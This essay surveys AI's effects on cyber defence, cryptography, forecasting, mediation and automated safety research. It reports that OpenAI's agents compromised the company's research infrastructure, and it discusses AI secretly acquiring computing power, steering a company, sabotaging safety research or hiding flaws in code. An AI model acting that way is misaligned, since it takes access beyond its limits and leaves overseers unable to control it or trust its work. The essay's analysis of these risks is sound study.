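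Labour used to be the obstacle to formal verification. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, about 435 lines per person-year, a million-line program would take some 2,300 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this because their fabrications do little harm here. If a model invents a nonsensical proof, the checking program rejects it and the model tries again.

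In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that formal verification with AI works on real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

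The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude proved only that certain library code does not crash. The libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether they crash. Each test enters a library at a particular point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 such points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other processors, and code that no test reaches remains unproved.

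Even so, until recently this protective work cost too much for almost anyone to attempt. It best suits small, widely used pieces of code. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, recommends starting with programs under 200,000 lines and finding other protections for larger ones. Proofs about code also don't protect against stolen passwords or forgotten servers, and attackers were exploiting weaknesses of that sort in the autumn.

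### What attackers gained

In November, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools meant for authorised security testing with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though that could change if someone designs quieter tools.

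The models involved were often old. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a security conference in November about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw.

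Staged access to the newest models could not have prevented attacks like this one, because the attackers used models that developers had released long ago. They exploited fixable weaknesses that remained mostly because the victims had not installed known defences.

Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reported that some security companies had so much work by December that they were turning clients away, although others said this did not match their experience. Defenders may have been ahead earlier in the year. In late September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June with no comparable rise in attacks. Horne still saw no such rise in early November, but three weeks later his agency reported one and dated it to September. If that date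 is right, the defenders' lead lasted about a summer, and the authorities took two months to confirm that it had ended.

Dave Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, had predicted in September that attackers would benefit first. An attack either gets in or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear measure of success. An attacker also loses little when an attempt fails. A defender works on live systems, where a faulty repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that appear to be partly the result of mass patching.

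AI is strong at work that a computer can check, but that covers only part of a defender's job. A computer can check a proof about a software library, whereas it is much harder to check in advance that installing the new library won't stop a hospital's booking system from working.

The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not last either, because it concerns attacks by people using older models. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours.

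### How long a head start has to be

Suppose defenders get a powerful new model in month 0 and use it to find a serious flaw in a program that runs on ten million computers. The program's maker releases a repair in month 2. Every two months after that, half of the computers still without the repair install it. In month 8, an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, becomes good enough to find the same flaw. By then the number of vulnerable computers has halved three times, leaving 1.25 million, or 12.5%.

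The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time is instructive.

| Repair released | Time for half the remaining computers to install it | Open-weight models catch up | Still vulnerable then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 2 months | Month 8 | 12.5% |
| Month 2 | 2 months | Month 5 | 35% |
| Month 1 | 2 months | Month 5 | 25% |
| Month 2 | 1 month | Month 5 | 12.5% |

If open-weight models catch up three months sooner, nearly three times as many computers are vulnerable when they do. Developing patches twice as fast offsets less than half of that increase, while installing them twice as fast offsets all of it. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws and developing patches much more than installing them.

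The example also understates the risk to defenders. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after a published repair, so they may not need a model that could have found the flaw unaided. In the worst case, the danger begins in month 2, when all ten million computers are vulnerable, and they stay vulnerable for an average of 2.9 months (the halving time divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A longer head start doesn't shorten this period, but automatic updates do. If half the remaining computers updated every three days, the average would fall to about four days.

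Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. That fits Buterin's optimism about the long run, but it is less reassuring for hospitals that can't afford to replace old equipment before attacks reach them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is harder to repair than a program. When a program has a flaw, its maker can quietly prepare a new version. But if a widely used cryptographic method has a weakness, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another, which usually takes years.

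The early findings in 2026 came at a good time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, and Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking things. A weakness in a candidate does far less harm if it is found before anybody depends on it. On 30 November Anthropic published further work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new methods, which also left deployed systems safe.

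Other findings did concern methods in use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027 instead of "several years out".

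This is an attempt to follow Bostrom's recommendation by putting the defence in place before the attack spreads, but it has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement names no algorithm, so organisations can't tell which systems to replace first. The official warnings of 2 December were also confusing. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat, while in another the NSA alone described "a significant threat". Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but without knowing how far off, companies will find it hard to decide how much to spend.

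Secrecy also has to last a long time. If rival or open-weight models could find the same weaknesses by August 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished moving just in time, but an organisation that took three years from December 2026 would be exposed for more than two years. Switching doesn't protect old messages either, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a way to break the encryption is available. If a clinic's records must stay private for ten years and the clinic takes two years to switch, the last records it sends under the old encryption are safe only if nobody can break that encryption for twelve years.

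One way to gain time is to stop looking for weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency has since pushed back on such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the joint statement announced no pause.

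Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing this research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give people time to respond. But she argues that people trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so a pause would also stop the testing of the replacements. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and acknowledges this interest.

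The recent findings support her second argument. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that such discoveries become likely once models are good enough, and other developers' models will reach that level too. A pause at two companies would then delay further discoveries only until the next developer catches up. The delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to switch to new cryptographic methods, and a pause limited to attacks on existing cryptography need not stop work on the new kind. Restricting which models the public can use to find weaknesses, as both companies say they are doing, seems better because it delays attackers without leaving defenders unaware of the weaknesses.

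Two companies and a few government officials decided what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A small group can keep a secret and act quickly, but outsiders cannot judge whether it chose well.

### Would this work in biology?

Biology has no equivalent of an automatic software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first large campaigns with fully tested vaccines began that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but a year later about four in ten people worldwide had still not had a dose. Defenders who got a capable AI model eight months before everyone else could repair a good deal of software in that time, but they could not expect to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

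Defenders against pathogens also can't remove every weakness in advance. A software company can search its code and fix the flaws it finds, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system, and a vaccine against one pathogen may be useless against the next. Publishing a software flaw at least prompts people to install a repair that already exists, whereas a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous would help attackers long before it helped anyone else.

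The NCSC's advice about ordinary good practice carries over to biology better than staged access does. Clean indoor air, stocks of good masks and early detection of outbreaks work against many diseases, including unidentified ones, and governments can put them in place before any particular threat appears. Buterin favours defences of this kind. But they are slow to install, so a government that waits until AI has made biological attacks easier will act too late. Until they are in place, safety depends more on keeping dangerous abilities out of public models, which is a weak point because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

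## Building tools for judgement and coordination early

Software patches and clean indoor air protect people from particular kinds of attack. AI could also help people see dangers coming and agree on how to respond. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people worried about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should try to get such tools built early.

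The proposed tools fall into three groups. Some improve judgement, for example by forecasting events, checking facts or helping people think through moral questions. Others help groups coordinate, by finding deals that suit everyone or checking that each side keeps its promises. The rest address specific risks and include screening for pandemic viruses, better security for AI models, and automated research into AI safety.

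Forethought does not expect anyone to bring such tools forward by decades, because companies tend to build a valuable application soon after it becomes possible. The most profitable ones might arrive only weeks or months sooner. That could still be enough for a remedy to arrive before the danger it addresses. If AI makes it easy to design a dangerous virus in month 20 and good screening arrives in month 22, bringing the screening forward by three months would put it in place a month before the danger.

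Speeding up a remedy puts it ahead of a danger only when the two would have arrived close together, and usually nobody knows whether they will. Suppose the remedy is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it. Speeding it up by three months then has about a 6% chance of reversing the order and a 44% chance of shortening the dangerous period by three months without eliminating it. Those odds are good if the work takes few resources and the danger is grave, but most such efforts would not change which came first.

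### How to speed up a tool

A tool's supporters can work on its data, its scaffolding, its share of computing power, and the obstacles to its use.

Data includes ways of grading a model's work. Someone who wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect records of past mistakes, and someone who wants better negotiation software could write a test for it. A good test gives developers a target, and they can often use it to train models automatically.

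Scaffolding is ordinary software built around a model to divide up a task, fetch information and combine the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the company Cassi AI uses it for forecasting. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system gives a final probability.

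Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems like this one. So specialised work can give people access to a capability about six months early, the kind of gain Forethought had in mind. The work has to be repeated with each generation of models, though. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* of 39 developers found that scaffolding made a much larger difference once everybody was using the best models.

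As AI takes over research, progress on each application will depend more on how much computing power it gets. Supporters of protective tools can ask company leaders and governments to commit some computing power to these tools in advance. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, by designing clearer interfaces, protecting users' privacy, or preparing ministries to adopt tools quickly.

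One group can often build these tools without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a technology usually requires many groups to cooperate. If ten companies promise not to release a dangerous product, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of building a useful tool, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Forethought adds that trying to slow a technology creates conflict with the people who want it, while hardly anyone objects to a better fact-checker.

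This advantage is greater for building tools than for using them. One company can write a program that monitors compliance with a treaty, but the program is useless until rival governments give it access to their records. Somebody also has to persuade the company leaders who control the computing power.

### AI forecasting in 2026

Forecasting has the best evidence of any judgement tool, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won the seasonal contest before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he had already changed his mind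 by August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

A separate Metaculus comparison ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The team result also depended heavily on which bots were included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

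The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, between AI systems and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the best AI system's as 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8. Always answering 50% would earn 50 points, and perfect foresight would earn 100. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, and it has to adjust for their difficulty. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

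Part of ForecastBench may also measure the wrong skill. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. An AI system could therefore come close to the superforecasters on these questions largely by staying near the market price, but a minister with a new question about AI policy would have no such price to copy.

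The questions in these contests are also easier to settle than the ones policymakers care about most. In its spring round, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. A government considering a six-month delay in AI development wants to know what would happen with and without the delay. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs. In November, experts there still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at these questions.

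Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to halt AI development after a serious accident, so accidents might be more common in futures with a halt even if halting prevents some of them. An AI forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by estimating results for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but which an AI could handle. The estimates are hard to check because history can't be rerun. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

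Forecasts of AI progress have been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Existing tools seem weakest at forecasting new technologies and their strategic effects, the forecasts Forethought especially wanted.

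### Mediation, negotiation and verification

Negotiators often miss deals that both sides would prefer, because each side hides what it wants. Suppose one AI company would accept a short delay, and its rival would accept inspections that revealed no trade secrets. A mediator who heard from both privately could suggest a short delay with confidential inspections.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested something similar with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs had finished, a language model interviewed each side separately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it. The other pairs kept their original deals. People in the pairs the AI helped were more satisfied, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.38 to 1.11), and thought the agreement was fairer.

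Because either side can keep the original deal, a poor suggestion does little damage, so rivals might accept this kind of help before they would let AI conduct the negotiation. But satisfaction is an imperfect measure of a deal, since people may feel better just because somebody asked what they wanted.

Another experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), compared the agreements reached under AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediators did better when the two sides had more to gain from trading concessions. They also suggested such trades about five times as often as the human mediators, although the study did not establish that the suggestions caused the better results.

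AI can also help people prepare for mediation. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), preparing with an AI system and preparing with human mediators raised people's trust and confidence by broadly similar amounts. The AI was better at working out what people wanted, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans. The study did not test whether better preparation leads to better agreements in serious disputes.

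A government negotiating over AI would have far more reason to deceive a mediator than someone selling a web domain would. No mediator can fully solve this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied sales in which the buyer and seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more. They proved that no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy, because both sides can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. An AI mediator could make lying less rewarding in many cases, but some good deals would still fail.

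Treaty verification is still mostly at the design stage. Suppose two AI companies agree to limit the size of their training runs. An AI inspector could read each company's records, report only whether any run exceeded the limit, and then delete its copies. Both companies would have to be sure that the inspector was running the agreed program and could not leak what it read. They would also need to know that the records were complete. This may be the hardest part, because an AI can read logs quickly but won't find a training run in them if the company has left out the data centre where it took place.

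### Misuse of coordination tools

Tools that help rivals cooperate can also help conspirators. Somebody planning a coup today risks exposure whenever they approach a possible accomplice. A confidential AI go-between could find willing people without revealing who was asking. Companies could use the same service to fix prices. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it.

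Commitment tools, which make a promise or threat hard to withdraw, are a particular concern. A threat that a program will carry out automatically is more believable, so rivals may rush to commit themselves first. Even a well-meant commitment can turn out badly. For example, a treaty that software enforces for fifty years might ban a method of training AI that researchers later find to be the safest.

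Good design can reduce these dangers. Participants could announce their talks and publish the resulting rules without revealing commercial secrets. Verification could come well before automatic enforcement, since governments that discover a violation can still discuss how to respond. Treaties could expire unless the parties renew them. None of this would stop conspirators from building a secret version, so speeding up confidential tools in general looks riskier than speeding up a particular inspection system.

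### Faster AI and the market

Work on protective tools might also make AI advance faster. Forethought thinks the effect would be very small for something like negotiation software, which might attract investment to AI but would also take talented people away from work more central to AI progress. Other tools, especially those that automate research, could speed up AI noticeably. Their supporters have to weigh the benefit of having them early against the lost preparation time.

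The invented figures used earlier for transition risk illustrate the trade-off. In that example, the first year of preparation cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, so a tool that brought superintelligence forward by two weeks would add about 0.04 percentage points of risk. Leaving aside its other effects, the tool would be worth building if it reduced the risk by more than that. A tool that brought superintelligence forward by six months would have to reduce the risk by about half a percentage point.

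Markets may supply many of these tools anyway. Businesses have obvious uses for better forecasts and negotiations, and several start-ups already sell AI forecasts. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to supply a missing tool, and that supporters can choose tools with few paying customers. It also accepts that fast progress can make a project obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. It therefore prefers collecting good data to building scaffolding for one model, because the data can help train many models.

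The 2026 results weaken the case for spending charitable money on ordinary forecasting, since several companies are already improving it and general models are catching up with them. But conditional forecasting for governments and confidential treaty inspection have fewer likely buyers. In 2025 Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful applications. That share is harder to justify if many of them would compete with forecasting start-ups.

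### Whether decision-makers will use them

Better forecasts don't help if the people in charge ignore them. Alexander says it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. People who work on AI safety are more receptive and could use forecasts in their policy work and grant decisions, but they mostly need predictions about AI.

Decision-makers who only receive a probability from a machine might also miss the benefits of forecasting for themselves. Harford argues that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes people think about the future in a structured way. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes scenario-planning software that would let people explore the likely results of different choices, which might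 preserve some of these benefits.

So far, these tools do not appear to have changed any major decision about AI. The strongest forecasting results are only months old, and a company that consulted an AI forecaster before releasing a model would have little reason to publicise it, so outsiders could easily miss any influence. Better predictions may also leave some decisions unchanged. A company that already believes a race is dangerous may keep racing because it expects its rivals to do the same. To stop, it would need an agreement it could trust its rivals to keep, and the tools for checking such agreements are much less developed than those for forecasting.

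## Automating safety research before capabilities research

Forethought's list of protective tools includes AI that does research on AI safety, and some leading AI companies are counting on it. They hope that each generation of AI systems will help make the next one safe, taking on more of the work each time, until people can hand most of it over. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could work on safety too.

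An AI that can do safety research could also work on making AI more capable, and it might be better at that than at safety. OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in safety will keep pace. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, developers will have more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. If it speeds up safety research first, safety methods could be ready when developers need them.

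### How the safety tax rises and falls

The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building AI of a given ability safely rather than carelessly. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks it behaves differently for AI than for other dangerous technologies because better AI, unlike better solar panels, might help people do research and negotiate treaties. AI can therefore change both how much safety work its successors need and how much of that work developers are able to do. Automating safety research early lowers the tax, while automating capabilities research early raises it, because safety researchers have to keep up with faster progress. AI that helps rivals reach agreements makes a high tax easier to bear, provided it arrives before the tax peaks.

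Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first AGI, to peak when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent, and then to fall. A system about as capable as a person would struggle to gain much power. To compete secretly with the leading AI companies, it would need to obtain an enormous amount of computing power without anyone noticing. It could try to steer a company from inside, but the staff would be watching for signs of this.

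By the time AI far exceeds human ability, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of AI safety. Developers might then know how to build AI that reasons safely by design and needs little supervision.

The middle period is the most dangerous partly because progress may be most uneven then. Before this period, automation advances at human speed, so AI can't become much better at one kind of research than at another. After it, AI can do every kind of research well, and progress in each depends mainly on how much computing power people give it. During the middle period, AI could be superhuman at capabilities research but mediocre at safety research.

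Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, and the fall at the end seems the least certain part. It depends on AI becoming good at reasoning about questions nobody can test directly, such as whether a much more powerful system would do something terrible. So far, AI has done best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Cotton-Barratt replies that developers can select for this kind of reasoning by using small problems to which they know the answers. That might work, but nobody knows how far skill on those problems would carry over to questions that can't be tested.

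The claim about early AGI has been partly tested. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It noticed the problem, as Cotton-Barratt would expect, but only after the agents had acted.

### Two kinds of research at different speeds

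Suppose one step in AI capability takes 12 months of research without AI help, and the safety work for that step also takes 12 months. If both start together, they finish together. Now suppose AI makes capabilities research six times as fast and safety research three times as fast. The capability step then takes 2 months and the safety work takes 4, so the safety work finishes two months late even though it is faster than before.

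The delay grows if each team goes straight on to the next step. The last column of the table shows what happens if safety research becomes twelve times as fast after its first two steps.

| Step | Capability work done | Safety work done, threefold speed-up | Safety work done, speed-up rises to twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| 2 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 9 |
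| 4 | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 10 |
| 5 | Month 10 | Month 20 | Month 11 |
| 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 12 |

With a constant threefold speed-up, the safety team has finished only two and a half steps' worth of work by month 10, when the fifth capability step is complete. If the team uses the newest AI in its research, it relies on a system it hasn't yet made safe.

A careful developer could wait for the safety work before taking each new step. When people did everything by hand, waiting caused no delay, because safety and capabilities work finished together. Now waiting doubles the length of every step, and after five steps the careful developer is 10 months behind a rival that didn't wait. So even if AI speeds up safety research, a company in a race can lose more ground by waiting for it.

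The shortfall stops growing if safety research also becomes six times as fast. Doubling the people and computing power devoted to safety would have the same effect, if the work can be divided without losing efficiency. Holding capabilities research to a threefold speed-up would also work, for example by limiting how much AI contributes to it. An existing shortfall shrinks only if safety research becomes faster than capabilities research, as in the last column. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. In the table, such a burst lets safety work catch up with the newest system in month 11, but each of the first five systems still arrives before the safety work for it is finished.

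The example also assumes that every step needs the same amount of safety work. If the third step needed twice as much, as it might near Cotton-Barratt's peak, the threefold column would slip by another four months from that step on.

### Which research AI is likely to speed up first

Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two imagined worlds. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, and a single year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. Because research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, depends on new concepts and lacks clear measures of success, it doesn't speed up much until 2032, when it is far behind. In the other world, AI helps with many kinds of research in 2030, but capabilities progress depends mostly on more computing power, so extra research labour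 adds little. By the time AI can speed up capabilities research in 2032, safety researchers have solved the main problems.

To guess which world is more likely, Wehner scored five safety fields and five capabilities fields from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including task length, dependence on new insights and how easily researchers can tell whether they succeeded. He combined his own scores with those of several AI models and weighted the factors by importance. A higher score means that AI should speed up the field more easily. The capabilities fields averaged 6.45 and the safety fields 5.21. Software that turns models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The two groups overlapped. Testing models for dangerous abilities, a safety field, scored 5.93, higher than the 5.37 for the capabilities field of improving pretraining, the first and most expensive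 stage of training.

Capabilities research has its largest advantage over safety research in feedback. Researchers can measure how much a change improves training efficiency, and an AI can try hundreds of variations against the same measure. But they can't safely test whether a powerful AI is trustworthy by giving it the chance to seize power. The capabilities fields averaged 7.5 on feedback, and the safety fields averaged 3.4.

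Safety research has an advantage almost as large, because a shortage of computing power holds it back less. Wehner gave the two factors equal weight, so they nearly cancel. Most of the remaining gap comes from safety's greater need for new insights, companies' weaker commercial interest in it, and the risk that an untrustworthy AI would sabotage it. The safety fields would come out ahead only if the weight on computing power more than doubled. Wehner spent about a week on the model and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

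One commenter on his post thought that progress in capabilities research would become slower to measure. Once AI does well on week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is better could also take weeks, unless developers find a quick substitute test, while many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. The argument doesn't apply to all capabilities research, since pretraining already has a quick measure in how well a model predicts text, and developers can make training cheaper without changing what the model can do.

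But safety tests may also get longer. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many runs of that length to study a rare failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) expect this could make safety research improve more slowly than capabilities research.

A better reason to think safety research needn't lag behind capabilities research everywhere is that much of it is engineering. Researchers have to write monitoring software, build simulated workplaces for testing agents, and run the same test on many models. Ben West, another commenter, adds that quantity sometimes matters more than quality. A thousand examples of an AI hiding a flaw in code can help researchers build a detector, even if an expert would spot every flaw, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas for improving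 pretraining are probably useless.

### What AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's November figures give some idea of how much research its agents already do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, rather than from better models.

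Agents' success varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The 25% figure fits poorly with Wehner's model, in which efficient training and use of models had the second-highest score. Such code is fairly easy to test, so being easy to check doesn't seem to be enough for agents to do a task well. Monitoring training runs could help either safety or capabilities research, since researchers need to notice both misbehaving models and failing experiments.

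These figures don't give separate success rates for safety and capabilities research. The closest figure is for human effort. The workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes this to hiring, staff moving into safety work and the July incident. In the two-speed example, 77% more effort would cut the safety work from 4 months to about 2.3 at best, nearly closing the gap for one step. But a company can't easily repeat such an increase every few months, whereas its models may keep speeding up capabilities research.

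People still supply most of the direction. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the researchers discussed, they credited all to people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is an early sign of AI contributing ideas as well as labour, though these ideas were for making models more capable.

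Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research.

### Experiments in automated safety research

Two experiments published in 2026 had AI do safety research from start to finish. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without copying the weak model's mistakes. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

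score = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the weak model's accuracy were 60% and the best possible accuracy were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The copies of Claude proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and scored 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The copies did much better when each had a different starting point, even a vague one, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

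The methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one, which Claude developed on conversations, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best worked on mathematics but worsened the results on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring it, so the failure may not be fundamental.

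In August, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude tried to fix the problem in a small model for up to 48 hours. They could train the model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. Claude couldn't have the small model copy a stronger one, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

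This time the results carried over better. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in Petri, a 2025 auditing tool that simulates situations where a model might misbehave. But when Claude worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

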